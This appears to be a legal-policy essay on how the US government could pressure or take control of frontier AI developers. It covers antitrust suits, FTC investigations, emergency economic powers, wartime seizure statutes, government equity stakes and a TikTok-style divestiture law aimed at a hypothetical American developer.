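The FTC accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate competition. The FTC lost because the judge required proof that Meta still had a monopoly and found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). MediaPost reported that the FTC was still pursuing its appeal in October.

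An AI company could use Meta's defense even more easily, because the leading developer may change several times before a trial, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of similar ability. A monopoly suit is therefore a weak threat against any of them, unless an official mainly wants to impose legal costs and make the company's internal emails public.

### Investigations of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

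Most of the FTC's recent work on AI developers has concerned consumer protection, which requires no proof of a monopoly. One exception is a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that began under President Biden and continued under Ferguson, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children (Bloomberg Law, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025).

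In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened a wider investigation into the risks that AI companies' products pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, asking about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

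On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its public offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, saw this as apparent confirmation of the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. Anthropic had also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. But the evidence of unequal treatment is weak, because OpenAI had received a similar demand for documents and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies also had to testify. Anthropic completed its share sale the next month.

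Antitrust law has also become an obstacle to cooperation on safety. On September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to slow development together and asked the government to at least enable the discussions. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers would have to prove an actual agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

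Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worries that large developers would use a slowdown to keep out smaller rivals. The companies can answer that none of them can safely slow down alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Officials could promise in writing not to sue, perhaps in exchange for something else, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

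### Evidence of political use

In a conversation recorded in July 1971, President Nixon told an aide, Charles Colson, that threatening the television networks with an antitrust suit might do more to change their programming than filing one. The Justice Department sued ABC, CBS and NBC in April 1972. The tape proves that Nixon wanted to use the threat for political ends, but not that he caused the suits, and the department said its staff had been developing the case for years. A judge dismissed the suits in 1974 because the government had not produced Nixon's papers, but the department refiled them and all three networks eventually settled.

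Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN, a network he often attacked. His Justice Department sued in November 2017. AT&T alleged that the government had singled it out, and it requested records of communications with the White House. The department's antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, swore that the White House had not told him to sue. Judge Richard Leon refused the request because AT&T had not credibly shown that it was treated unequally. AT&T still won the case because the government could not prove that the merger would harm competition. *The New Yorker* reported in 2019 that Trump had told an adviser to get the suit filed, but it did not report that the instruction reached Delrahim.

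In January 2025, the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The department settled in June, days before trial. HPE had hired lobbyists with ties to the administration, and the department fired two senior antitrust officials after internal disputes over the case. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly alleged that the lobbyists' influence had corrupted the settlement. The department said it had settled on the merits and cited a national security interest in a stronger American competitor to China's Huawei.

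The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. Congress passed it partly because Nixon had intervened in an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT. A federal judge approved the HPE settlement in August 2026, despite state enforcers' concerns about political influence (Law360's *DOJ's HPE Merger Settlement Approved Over State Objections*). That approval does not disprove Alford's allegation, because a settlement can be acceptable even if lobbyists helped obtain it. Ghosh's *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons* argues that the law remains viable. But the Act does not cover FTC settlements or cases that officials quietly drop.

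**Media Matters**, a liberal watchdog group, reported in 2023 that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025, the FTC demanded the group's documents as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued, and in August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction blocking the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. She relied partly on hostile remarks that senior staff of FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had made about Media Matters before joining the agency. The FTC said it was investigating possible collusion among advertisers and had sent demands to other groups too. In October, the D.C. Circuit declined to lift the injunction. Neither ruling finally decided whether the demand was retaliatory.

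A merger can also give officials power over a company outside the deal. In 2025, the FTC let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not join boycotts based on publishers' political views. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for advertisers, alleges that the FTC wrote the terms to cut off its business, while the FTC says the terms prevent collusion. On appeal, judges questioned how the settlement and a related investigation had harmed NewsGuard (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). Omnicom wanted its merger, so it had little reason to object. A cloud provider might accept a condition that hurts an AI developer to get its own merger approved.

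### Why selective-enforcement defenses usually fail

Agencies cannot sue every offender, so judges let them choose which ones to sue. A company that claims selective enforcement must show that officials left similar companies alone and singled it out for an improper reason, such as its speech. Mergers are rarely alike, so the comparison is hard to make. The company also needs some evidence before it can demand the government's internal records, even though the best evidence is usually in them.

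Even good evidence that the government sued because a president disliked a company's owner may not end the case. Judges are reluctant to dismiss a suit on that ground if doing so would leave an unlawful monopoly in place, and if they do dismiss it, officials may be able to file it again.

Media Matters did better by claiming retaliation, which does not require a comparison with similar organizations. It also sued during the investigation, before the government had gathered evidence of a violation. A win at that stage may still be temporary. According to a June 2026 post under Techdirt's *andrew ferguson* tag, the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a court held that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment.

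### Remedies against an AI company

If the government wins a monopoly case, a judge can order the company to stop the unlawful conduct, end exclusive contracts, share data or license technology. The judge can also order a breakup, but the government has failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The three are the Google search case, the Meta case and a case over Google's advertising technology business, which the judge left intact while imposing a long list of limits on its conduct, Law360 reported.

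When the D.C. Circuit overturned an order to split Microsoft in 2001, it asked for a clear link between the unlawful conduct and the company's dominance. It also said that a company that had grown as a single unit would be harder to divide than one assembled through mergers. Most frontier AI companies have grown as single units. A judge could separate a developer's chatbot from the business that sells model access to other companies, but both depend on the same models, researchers and computing power.

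Making an investor sell its stake would be easier, and it can harm an AI company that isn't accused of anything. In November 2024, the Justice Department asked the judge in the Google search case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including the one in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that it would lose an important backer, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

Consumer protection cases may pose a greater danger to the models themselves. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, a photo app accused of misleading users about facial recognition, to delete the algorithms it had built with their photos. A frontier developer would fight such a demand, since its model may have cost billions of dollars, and a judge might find deletion out of proportion to a misleading privacy notice. But the FTC could prove deception without showing that the company dominates a market.

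## Using emergency powers or seizing the company

A president can declare an emergency within hours, far faster than the years an antitrust case takes. Emergency statutes then let him freeze property or close communications networks, and two older laws let officials take over the plant of a company that refuses to fill a military order. Congress wrote these laws with foreign enemies, radio stations and factories in mind, so they fit an American AI developer poorly. The Trump administration has instead acquired shares in private companies by negotiation, and in June 2026 Trump suggested doing the same with AI developers.

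### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA, which Trump used for his tariffs, dates from 1977. It branched off from the Trading with the Enemy Act and is now at the center of US sanctions, according to Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, a president must do the following:

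1. Identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
2. Declare a national emergency over that threat. A new threat needs a new declaration.
3. Consult Congress beforehand if possible, report to it immediately after acting, and report again every six months.

After declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the US president can freeze any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and can prohibit or compel dealings in it. An order can take effect as soon as he signs it, without a hearing. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who helped carry them out. He therefore cannot use IEEPA to take ownership of an American company.

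Having to declare an emergency is rarely an obstacle. Presidents relied wholly or mainly on IEEPA in 65 of 71 declared emergencies, according to a count cited by LawAI. They can also reuse an earlier emergency, as President Biden did in 2023 when he relied on a 2015 emergency over foreign hacking to tell Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

The foreign-interest requirement is harder to meet when the target is American. Suppose the Treasury Department tried to freeze Anthropic's assets because Singapore's GIC owns some of its shares. GIC has an interest in the shares, so officials could stop it from selling or voting them. But GIC's interest in Anthropic's weights and bank accounts is doubtful, because shareholders do not own a company's property. Treasury's own practice also favors the company, since the department automatically treats a firm's property as frozen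 only if sanctioned persons own at least half of the firm. SoftBank's share of OpenAI, for example, is far below that threshold.

Government lawyers would cite the cases of two American Muslim charities, the Holy Land Foundation and the Global Relief Foundation, whose assets Treasury froze after the September 11 attacks. Neither had foreign owners, but appeals courts refused to lift the freezes because foreigners could have an interest in money raised for use abroad. By that reasoning, officials could reach the files, prepaid credit and custom models that an AI company holds for foreign customers, but they would struggle to reach the rest of the company's property. In 2011 another appeals court held that Treasury had violated the Fourth Amendment by freezing an American charity's assets without a warrant.

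The government has a much stronger case for stopping foreign sales. A subscription sold to a foreigner is a transaction in which a foreigner has an interest, so officials would not have to prove that using a model remotely counts as an export. In 2024 Treasury used IEEPA to ban the supply of certain business software and cloud services to Russia. LawAI suggests that a president could also require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

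The company's best defense would be the exemption for informational materials, which Legion LegalTech raised against the June export order. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, because the app carries users' videos. Treasury interprets the exemption more narrowly in its sanctions rules, which exclude material that does not exist when the parties make their deal. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it, so Treasury would say a subscription is unprotected. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept that interpretation. Model weights exist in advance, but people cannot read them as they read a book, and LawAI considers their status unsettled.

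IEEPA would be least useful in a dispute like the one over the Pentagon's contract terms. The president may use its powers only to deal with the declared foreign threat, and an American company's refusal to sign a clause is a domestic problem.

### The information-technology supply-chain rules

In May 2019, Trump used IEEPA to create a separate power over information technology. Under Executive Order 13873 and the rules that followed, Commerce can ban or set conditions on a transaction if the technology comes from a person or company tied to a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. Commerce normally sends the parties an initial decision, gives them 30 days to respond, and finishes within 180 days. In June 2024 it used the rules to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling to customers in the United States.

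Commerce could use these rules to stop an American developer from buying Chinese equipment or building on a Chinese model. Officials might try to apply them to the developer's own model by arguing that Chinese citizens on its staff helped design it. Commerce declined to go that far in its 2025 rule on internet-connected cars, which does not ban a product solely because of an engineer's citizenship. That rule covers only cars, but it would make the opposite position on AI awkward to defend.

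### Closing or controlling communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities or put a government agency in control of them. The president can use this power over radio after proclaiming a national emergency, but over wire communications only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the director of the White House science office can then carry out the power in either case.

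The radio power also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a wide range of frequencies. LawAI writes that this could arguably include most computers and data centers, but considers such a use unprecedented and unlikely. The argument is weak because the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and a server's stray emissions can't be used for navigation. Congress added that requirement in 1951 to cover transmitters that could guide an enemy.

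The power over wires, which Congress added in 1942, comes closer to covering a data center. It applies to "any facility or station for wire communication", and the *Communications Act 1934* defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Prompts and answers travel over cables, so the government could argue that a data center counts because it receives and delivers messages. The company would reply that its model writes a new message after the transmission has ended. It could cite a 2005 case in which the D.C. Circuit held that similar wording did not let the Federal Communications Commission regulate what television sets do after they receive a broadcast.

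A court would probably agree with the company about the chips that run the model, but probably not about the routers and fiber lines that connect them to the internet, because those plainly carry communications. The government could close those links to take the service offline without touching the model.

If the government uses or controls a facility, it must compensate the owner. An owner that rejects the president's figure gets 75 percent of it and can sue for more. Judges would be reluctant to question whether a threat of war existed, but they might ask why officials acting under the proclamation disconnected only one company, especially one that had recently quarreled with the president.

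### Seizures from 1917 to 1945

President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, when wartime freight had jammed the lines to the eastern ports. A 1916 law let him control transportation systems during a war. He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, and Congress later guaranteed the owners payments based on their average income over three earlier years. The owners got their railroads back in March 1920. Wilson also took over the telephone and telegraph networks in 1918 under a separate resolution. That resolution was no longer in force when Congress considered the wire amendment during the Second World War.

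In June 1941, six months before the United States entered World War II, President Roosevelt sent troops to seize an aircraft factory in California and break a strike there. Congress gave him clearer authority in the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943. Officials seized dozens of businesses during the war, mostly to settle labor disputes, and usually left the existing managers in place.

The most useful of these cases for an AI company involved Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order business. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied the War Labor Board, and when the government seized the company in April 1944, soldiers carried him out of his office. After a second seizure that December, a district judge ruled that the 1943 act covered production but not retail. An appeals court reversed him, but the government returned the stores before the Supreme Court settled the question.

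### The two surviving seizure laws

The 1943 act has expired, but two laws still let officials take over a plant. The first comes from the 1948 draft law and appears in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*. When the Supreme Court rejected the steel seizure, the two statutes it mentioned were this one and the Defense Production Act. The second is the wartime power in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, which Congress put in its present form in the 1990s.

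| | Section 3816 of Title 50 | Section 4882 of Title 10 |
|---|---|---|
| When the president can use it | He finds that prompt delivery serves national security; no war or emergency is necessary | "In time of war or when war is imminent" |
| What he can order | "Articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program | "Necessary products or materials" of a type the company makes or could make |
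| Waiting period | For orders above $25 million, notice to two congressional committees and 60 days of continuous session | None |
| What he can take after a refusal | "Any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or other necessary military supplies |
| Payment | Fair compensation for goods and rent for the plant | The same |
| Maximum prison term | Three years | Three years |

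Under both laws, officials can take possession only after the company refuses or fails to fill an order. A company can therefore keep its premises by accepting the order under protest and suing, as it could with a rated order.

The 60-day waiting period makes section 3816 slow for any order large enough to matter to a frontier developer. The section also lets either house of Congress cancel such an order by resolution. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house cannot do this alone, so the cancellation clause is probably invalid. The notice requirement and the waiting period may still be valid.

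The Title 10 power is faster, but a court would have to decide what "war" means. Congress last declared war in 1942. A military appeals court held in 1970 that similar words in another law required a declared war, so the fighting in Vietnam did not count. "Imminent" is vaguer, and judges would probably defer if troops were already under attack.

### Whether "plant" covers a model or a data center

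The government's best argument is that section 3816 covers data centers. The section applies to any "other facility" capable of producing what the president orders, and a data center is a large industrial building full of machines. The *Montgomery Ward* appeal shows that judges in wartime may stretch the meaning of such words.

The word "articles" is more difficult for the government. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law means physical things and excludes digital files sent over the internet. A model's answers are also more like a service than a product, and neither seizure law mentions services. Congress included "services" in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the part of the Defense Production Act on rated orders, so its absence from the seizure laws looks deliberate. Officials could order physical drives containing a copy of the weights,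 but a judge might reject that as a way around the law's wording.

The word "exclusively" rules out most commercial models, because the military is not their only user. A model trained only for the Pentagon might qualify if Congress had specifically funded it. Under the Title 10 law, officials could more plausibly call AI a "necessary supply", but they would still have to argue that a data center manufactures it.

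Another problem is that Section 3816 only allows officials to take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order, and AI developers rent much of their computing power. If a developer refused an order, the government could perhaps take over a building that the developer holds on a twenty-year lease, but it could not take Amazon's data centers unless Amazon had refused an order too. A court would therefore probably reject the seizure of an AI model under either law, but officials might already have copied the weights.

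### Government shares in Intel and AIG

On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the U.S. government would take a 9.9 percent stake in the company. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. The government bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for about $8.9 billion. It paid with money that Intel had already won, or expected to win, under subsidy programs for making chips in the United States. The government has no board seat and must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business.

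The subsidy law provides for grants and loans and does not mention shares. Government lawyers can rely on a clause that lets the Commerce secretary make "other transactions" on terms he chooses. Critics reply that Congress meant to subsidize chip factories, not to make the government a shareholder. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, find no clear government-wide authority for such deals.

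The Intel deal had produced no known ruling on this question by early December 2026. Intel agreed to the terms, and taxpayers usually have no standing to challenge federal spending. A shareholder could accuse the directors of selling too cheaply, but judges give directors wide latitude in business decisions.

The rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG) shows how far this obstacle can protect a deal. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took 79.9 percent of the company as part of the deal. Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder before the rescue, sued for more than $25 billion. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand shares in return for a loan, but he awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless in a bankruptcy. In 2017 an appeals court threw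 out the ruling on authority because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue.

If officials demanded shares in return for an export license or a merger approval, an AI developer could argue, as Starr did, that no law authorized the demand. Unlike AIG, a financially healthy developer could also show real losses. But its directors would have to bring the claim, and they might prefer to accept the deal. The government would find it hard to repeat its Intel deal with AI developers, because it owes them no comparable subsidies to convert into shares.

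### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

AI executives were discussing nationalization before politicians proposed public stakes. In March 2026, Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if the government ran the project to build human-level AI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that the industry was inviting nationalization by threatening people's jobs and refusing the military.

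On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Altman had already privately pitched a government stake to officials. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that gives Americans part of the industry's profits. Vice President JD Vance later said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

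Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18 that would take a much larger share, through a one-time tax on the biggest AI companies of 50 percent of their stock. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* explains that seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block harmful decisions. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. A 5 percent annual dividend from the fund would pay each American just over $1,000.

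Altman told Sanders that he supported the principle but not the 50 percent, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026). In July he suggested that each leading developer give 5 percent to a national fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). For a company worth $1 trillion, shareholders would lose $50 billion under Altman's version and $500 billion under Sanders's.

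Other writers want full public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it.

The main legal objection to Sanders's bill is that it takes property without compensation. Huddleston and DeHaven quote law professor Ilya Somin, who calls it confiscation under the name of a tax. Sanders can answer that the Supreme Court does not treat taxes as takings. But most taxes are paid in money, and a demand for voting shares looks more like the raisin growers' case, in which the government took part of the crop itself. Trump's approach avoids this problem if companies really agree. Even then, agencies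 usually need a statute to accept a gift, and Congress would have to approve payments to households.

Opponents also worry about what officials would do as owners. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned of a "corporate-government fusion" that could lead to a Chinese-style social credit system. Huddleston and DeHaven add that a regulator may go easy on a company the government partly owns, and that an agency may prefer to buy from it. This is a serious concern when the same government decides which models need export licenses. If the government held nonvoting shares in every large developer, there would be less favoritism among them, but smaller rivals would still be at a disadvantage. A later administration could also use the shares for other purposes. Some progressives are already considering how to do so after the 2028 election, according to *Trump turned the government into an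 investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

Supporters reply that people whose work trained the models, and whose jobs the models may replace, deserve part of the gains. That is a good argument for sharing profits, but not for having officials vote the shares. Sanders argues for voting rights so that the public can slow AI down, but Congress could also try to do that through regulation.

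The essay *Soft Nationalization* argues that a complete government takeover of AI development is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. It predicts that officials will gain influence gradually through many separate powers. Events in 2026 fit that prediction better than they fit Ackerman's proposal.

### The first 72 hours of a seizure

Suppose war is imminent, a developer refuses a military order, and the president directs the Pentagon to take over the company under the Title 10 law. The company has an office in San Francisco, leases one data center, and rents the rest of its computing power from two cloud providers.

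Armed officers could control the office and the leased data center by midnight. The chief executive would do best to protest in writing, preserve every file and let them in. Company lawyers would ask a judge over the weekend for a restraining order, and the judge might rule on Monday. Meanwhile, officials would have these assets at least partly in their hands:

| Asset | Who controls it by Monday evening | What officials cannot compel under the seizure order |
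|---|---|---|
| Premises | The Pentagon | Access to buildings that belong to other companies |
| Cloud accounts | The cloud providers, in practice | A transfer by providers that have not refused an order themselves |
| Weights | Whoever holds the encryption keys | The return of copies stored abroad |
| Staff | Nobody | Work by anyone who resigns |

The cloud providers would probably block changes to the accounts until a judge told them whom to obey. If a provider cut off access by mistake, the developer's customers, including any hospitals and government agencies, could lose service.

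A judge could order the company's officers to hand over passwords and encryption keys, and could fine or jail them for refusing. The Supreme Court has held that a person who keeps a company's records cannot withhold them by claiming a right against self-incrimination. But a judge could not force engineers to stay and keep a model running, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. Employees could resign one by one, though a judge might forbid an organized walkout. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld heavy fines on a miners' union that went on strike in mines the government was operating.

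Officials who controlled the building would still normally need a warrant to read customers' conversations. They would therefore have to keep investigators away from stored chats while technicians used the same computers.

When the US government seized the steel mills in 1952, the companies' own managers kept them running. An AI service depends on fewer people, and any of them could find another job within days. To keep the service running, officials would need to sign contracts with the essential engineers before the seizure, which would probably alert the company.

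## Passing a law aimed at one company

Officials who want to use a seizure law on an AI developer must apply wording that Congress wrote for factories. Congress can avoid that problem by writing a new law for one company. In 2024 it ordered ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, to give up control of the US business of its video app TikTok or lose the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law, mainly because of ByteDance's exposure to the Chinese government. A similar law against an American developer would be much harder to defend.

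### How the TikTok law works

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act covers any app that ByteDance, TikTok or their subsidiaries operate. Because Congress named the two companies, officials did not have to prove anything about them. The president can add another company's app if it lets users share content, has more than a million monthly users, and poses a significant threat to national security. A foreign adversary (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) must also control the company, which means that:

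- the company has its headquarters or main place of business there, or exists under that country's laws;
- people or companies based there own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly; or
- someone based there can direct or control it.

Under the ban, app stores and internet hosting services cannot help distribute, maintain or update the app (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They face fines of up to $5,000 for each American user who gets access through them. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum fine was $850 billion. Users face no penalty.

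ByteDance had 270 days to avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that the sale would end foreign-adversary control and prevent any continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

| Date | Event |
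|---|---|
| March 5, 2024 | Sponsors introduce the bill in the House |
| March 13, 2024 | The House passes it, 352–65 |
| April 20, 2024 | The House passes a revised version as part of a foreign-aid package |
| April 23 and 24, 2024 | The Senate passes the package, 79–18, and President Biden signs it |
| May 7, 2024 | TikTok and ByteDance sue |
| December 6, 2024 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the law |
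| January 17, 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds it |
| January 19, 2025 | The ban takes effect |
| January 22, 2026 | The sale closes |

Congress took only 50 days to pass the TikTok law, partly because it attached the bill to urgent aid for Ukraine and Israel. The bill originally gave ByteDance 180 days to divest TikTok, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417*, and extending that deadline helped win over senators. But officials had been trying to separate TikTok from ByteDance since 2020, first through emergency powers and a CFIUS order and then through negotiations.

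### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

TikTok's *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* (2024) argued that Congress had never before singled out and banned one forum for speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected all of the company's constitutional claims. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only the First Amendment question and ruled a week after hearing arguments.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. A law that restricts speech because of its message must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The justices instead applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting Americans' data, whatever they said on TikTok. Under this easier test, a law must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

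TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data, since it had better ways to spy. The Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's prediction that China might. It also accepted that Congress did not have to choose the mildest remedy, and noted that ByteDance could end the ban by selling TikTok.

The government's second reason was that China might secretly change what Americans saw. That reason concerns content, so it could have triggered strict scrutiny. The Court avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

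The opinion gives limited support to a government that wants to target a different company. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration.

### The president's control after enactment

Biden said he would not enforce the ban during his last day in office (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok briefly shut down anyway and returned after Trump promised to protect its suppliers. On January 20, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He signed four more such orders, one in April, one in June and two in September, and the last ran until January 23, 2026. He never made the certification the law required for even one extension.

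Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their app stores until February 13, 2025, after the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would not be liable. Attorney General Pam Bondi later told companies the department was giving up any claims against them. She argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. That argument is hard to reconcile with a law that Congress passed on national security grounds and the Supreme Court had just upheld. But only the attorney general can enforce the ban, so nobody else could easily challenge the delay.

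Trump approved the sale in a September 2025 order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. He found that a new American joint venture would satisfy the law because ByteDance would own less than 20 percent, the law's threshold for foreign-adversary control. When the deal closed, the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each held 15 percent, ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and other investors held the remaining 35.1 percent. ByteDance also kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses and reportedly licenses its algorithm to the venture, which is meant to retrain it on American data. Critics doubt that this ends the operational relationship between ByteDance and TikTok's American business, but Congress left that judgment to the president.

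The TikTok sale closed 21 months after Biden signed the law and a year after the ban took effect. During that year Trump decided whether TikTok could operate, who could buy it and which ties ByteDance could keep. An AI developer under a similar law would have to bargain with the president even if Congress had set a firm deadline, and its cloud providers might cut it off unless they had a written promise that they would not be fined.

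### If the target were American

Suppose Congress ordered Larkspur, an invented American AI developer, to sell its model business within 270 days to a buyer the president approves. After the deadline, any cloud provider that hosted Larkspur's models would face large fines. The outcome in court would depend heavily on why Congress passed the law. It might have acted because Larkspur publicly refused to let the military use its models without limits, or because Larkspur failed to protect its model weights from foreign spies.

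The Constitution's **Bill of Attainder Clause** forbids Congress to pass a law that punishes a specific person or group without a trial. The law names Larkspur, which has had no trial, so the dispute would be over whether a forced sale is punishment.

The test comes from *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After Richard Nixon resigned, he made an agreement that would have let him destroy his White House tapes. Congress ordered the government to keep the tapes and some 42 million pages of his papers. Nixon argued that it was punishing him, since the law applied to no other president. The Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2, calling him "a legitimate class of one" because his were the only presidential records in immediate danger. It examined three things:

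1. whether the law imposes a traditional punishment, such as prison, banishment, confiscation of property or exclusion from an occupation;
2. whether the law, given its burdens, reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment; and
3. whether the record shows that Congress meant to punish.

Two companies lost under this test after Congress barred federal agencies from buying their products. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit found that Congress was protecting government computers from Russian intrusion, not punishing the company. Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else, and by its own account federal sales were about 0.03 percent of its American revenue. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas ruled against Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, for similar reasons. That law also barred agencies from contracting with companies that used certain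 Huawei equipment, but Huawei could keep selling to any customer willing to give up federal business.

Those rulings would help Congress defend a law that only barred agencies from buying Larkspur's models, even though Larkspur is American. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a law that cut off federal money to ACORN, an American community group, by name. The order to sell is much harsher because it takes Larkspur out of its main business. The D.C. Circuit upheld such an order for TikTok, but selling the app directly cut its link to China. Larkspur has no such link, so Congress would have to explain why a sale would protect the weights better than a strict security standard would.

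Larkspur could also cite a 2002 ruling against New York State. After an accident shut down a nuclear plant, the state's legislature blamed the owner, Consolidated Edison, and barred it from charging customers for the cost of the outage. A federal appeals court held that the law was a bill of attainder. It also held that the clause protects corporations, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

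Larkspur would probably win a challenge to the law if Congress had passed it because the company refused to work with the military, especially if lawmakers had talked about punishing the company. A law passed over concerns about spies would be a closer case, but a forced sale would still look excessive if Congress had not tried milder measures first.

**First Amendment.** The law about military use comes close to punishing Larkspur for its views. Government lawyers would say that Congress objected to a refusal to supply, not to an opinion. The courts divided over the same dispute in the case of Anthropic's designation. The law about spies is unrelated to Larkspur's message, so a judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most. The judge would defer somewhat to Congress on the danger of theft, but the case for forcing a sale would be weaker than it was for TikTok, because Larkspur's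 owners and managers have no duty to obey a foreign government.

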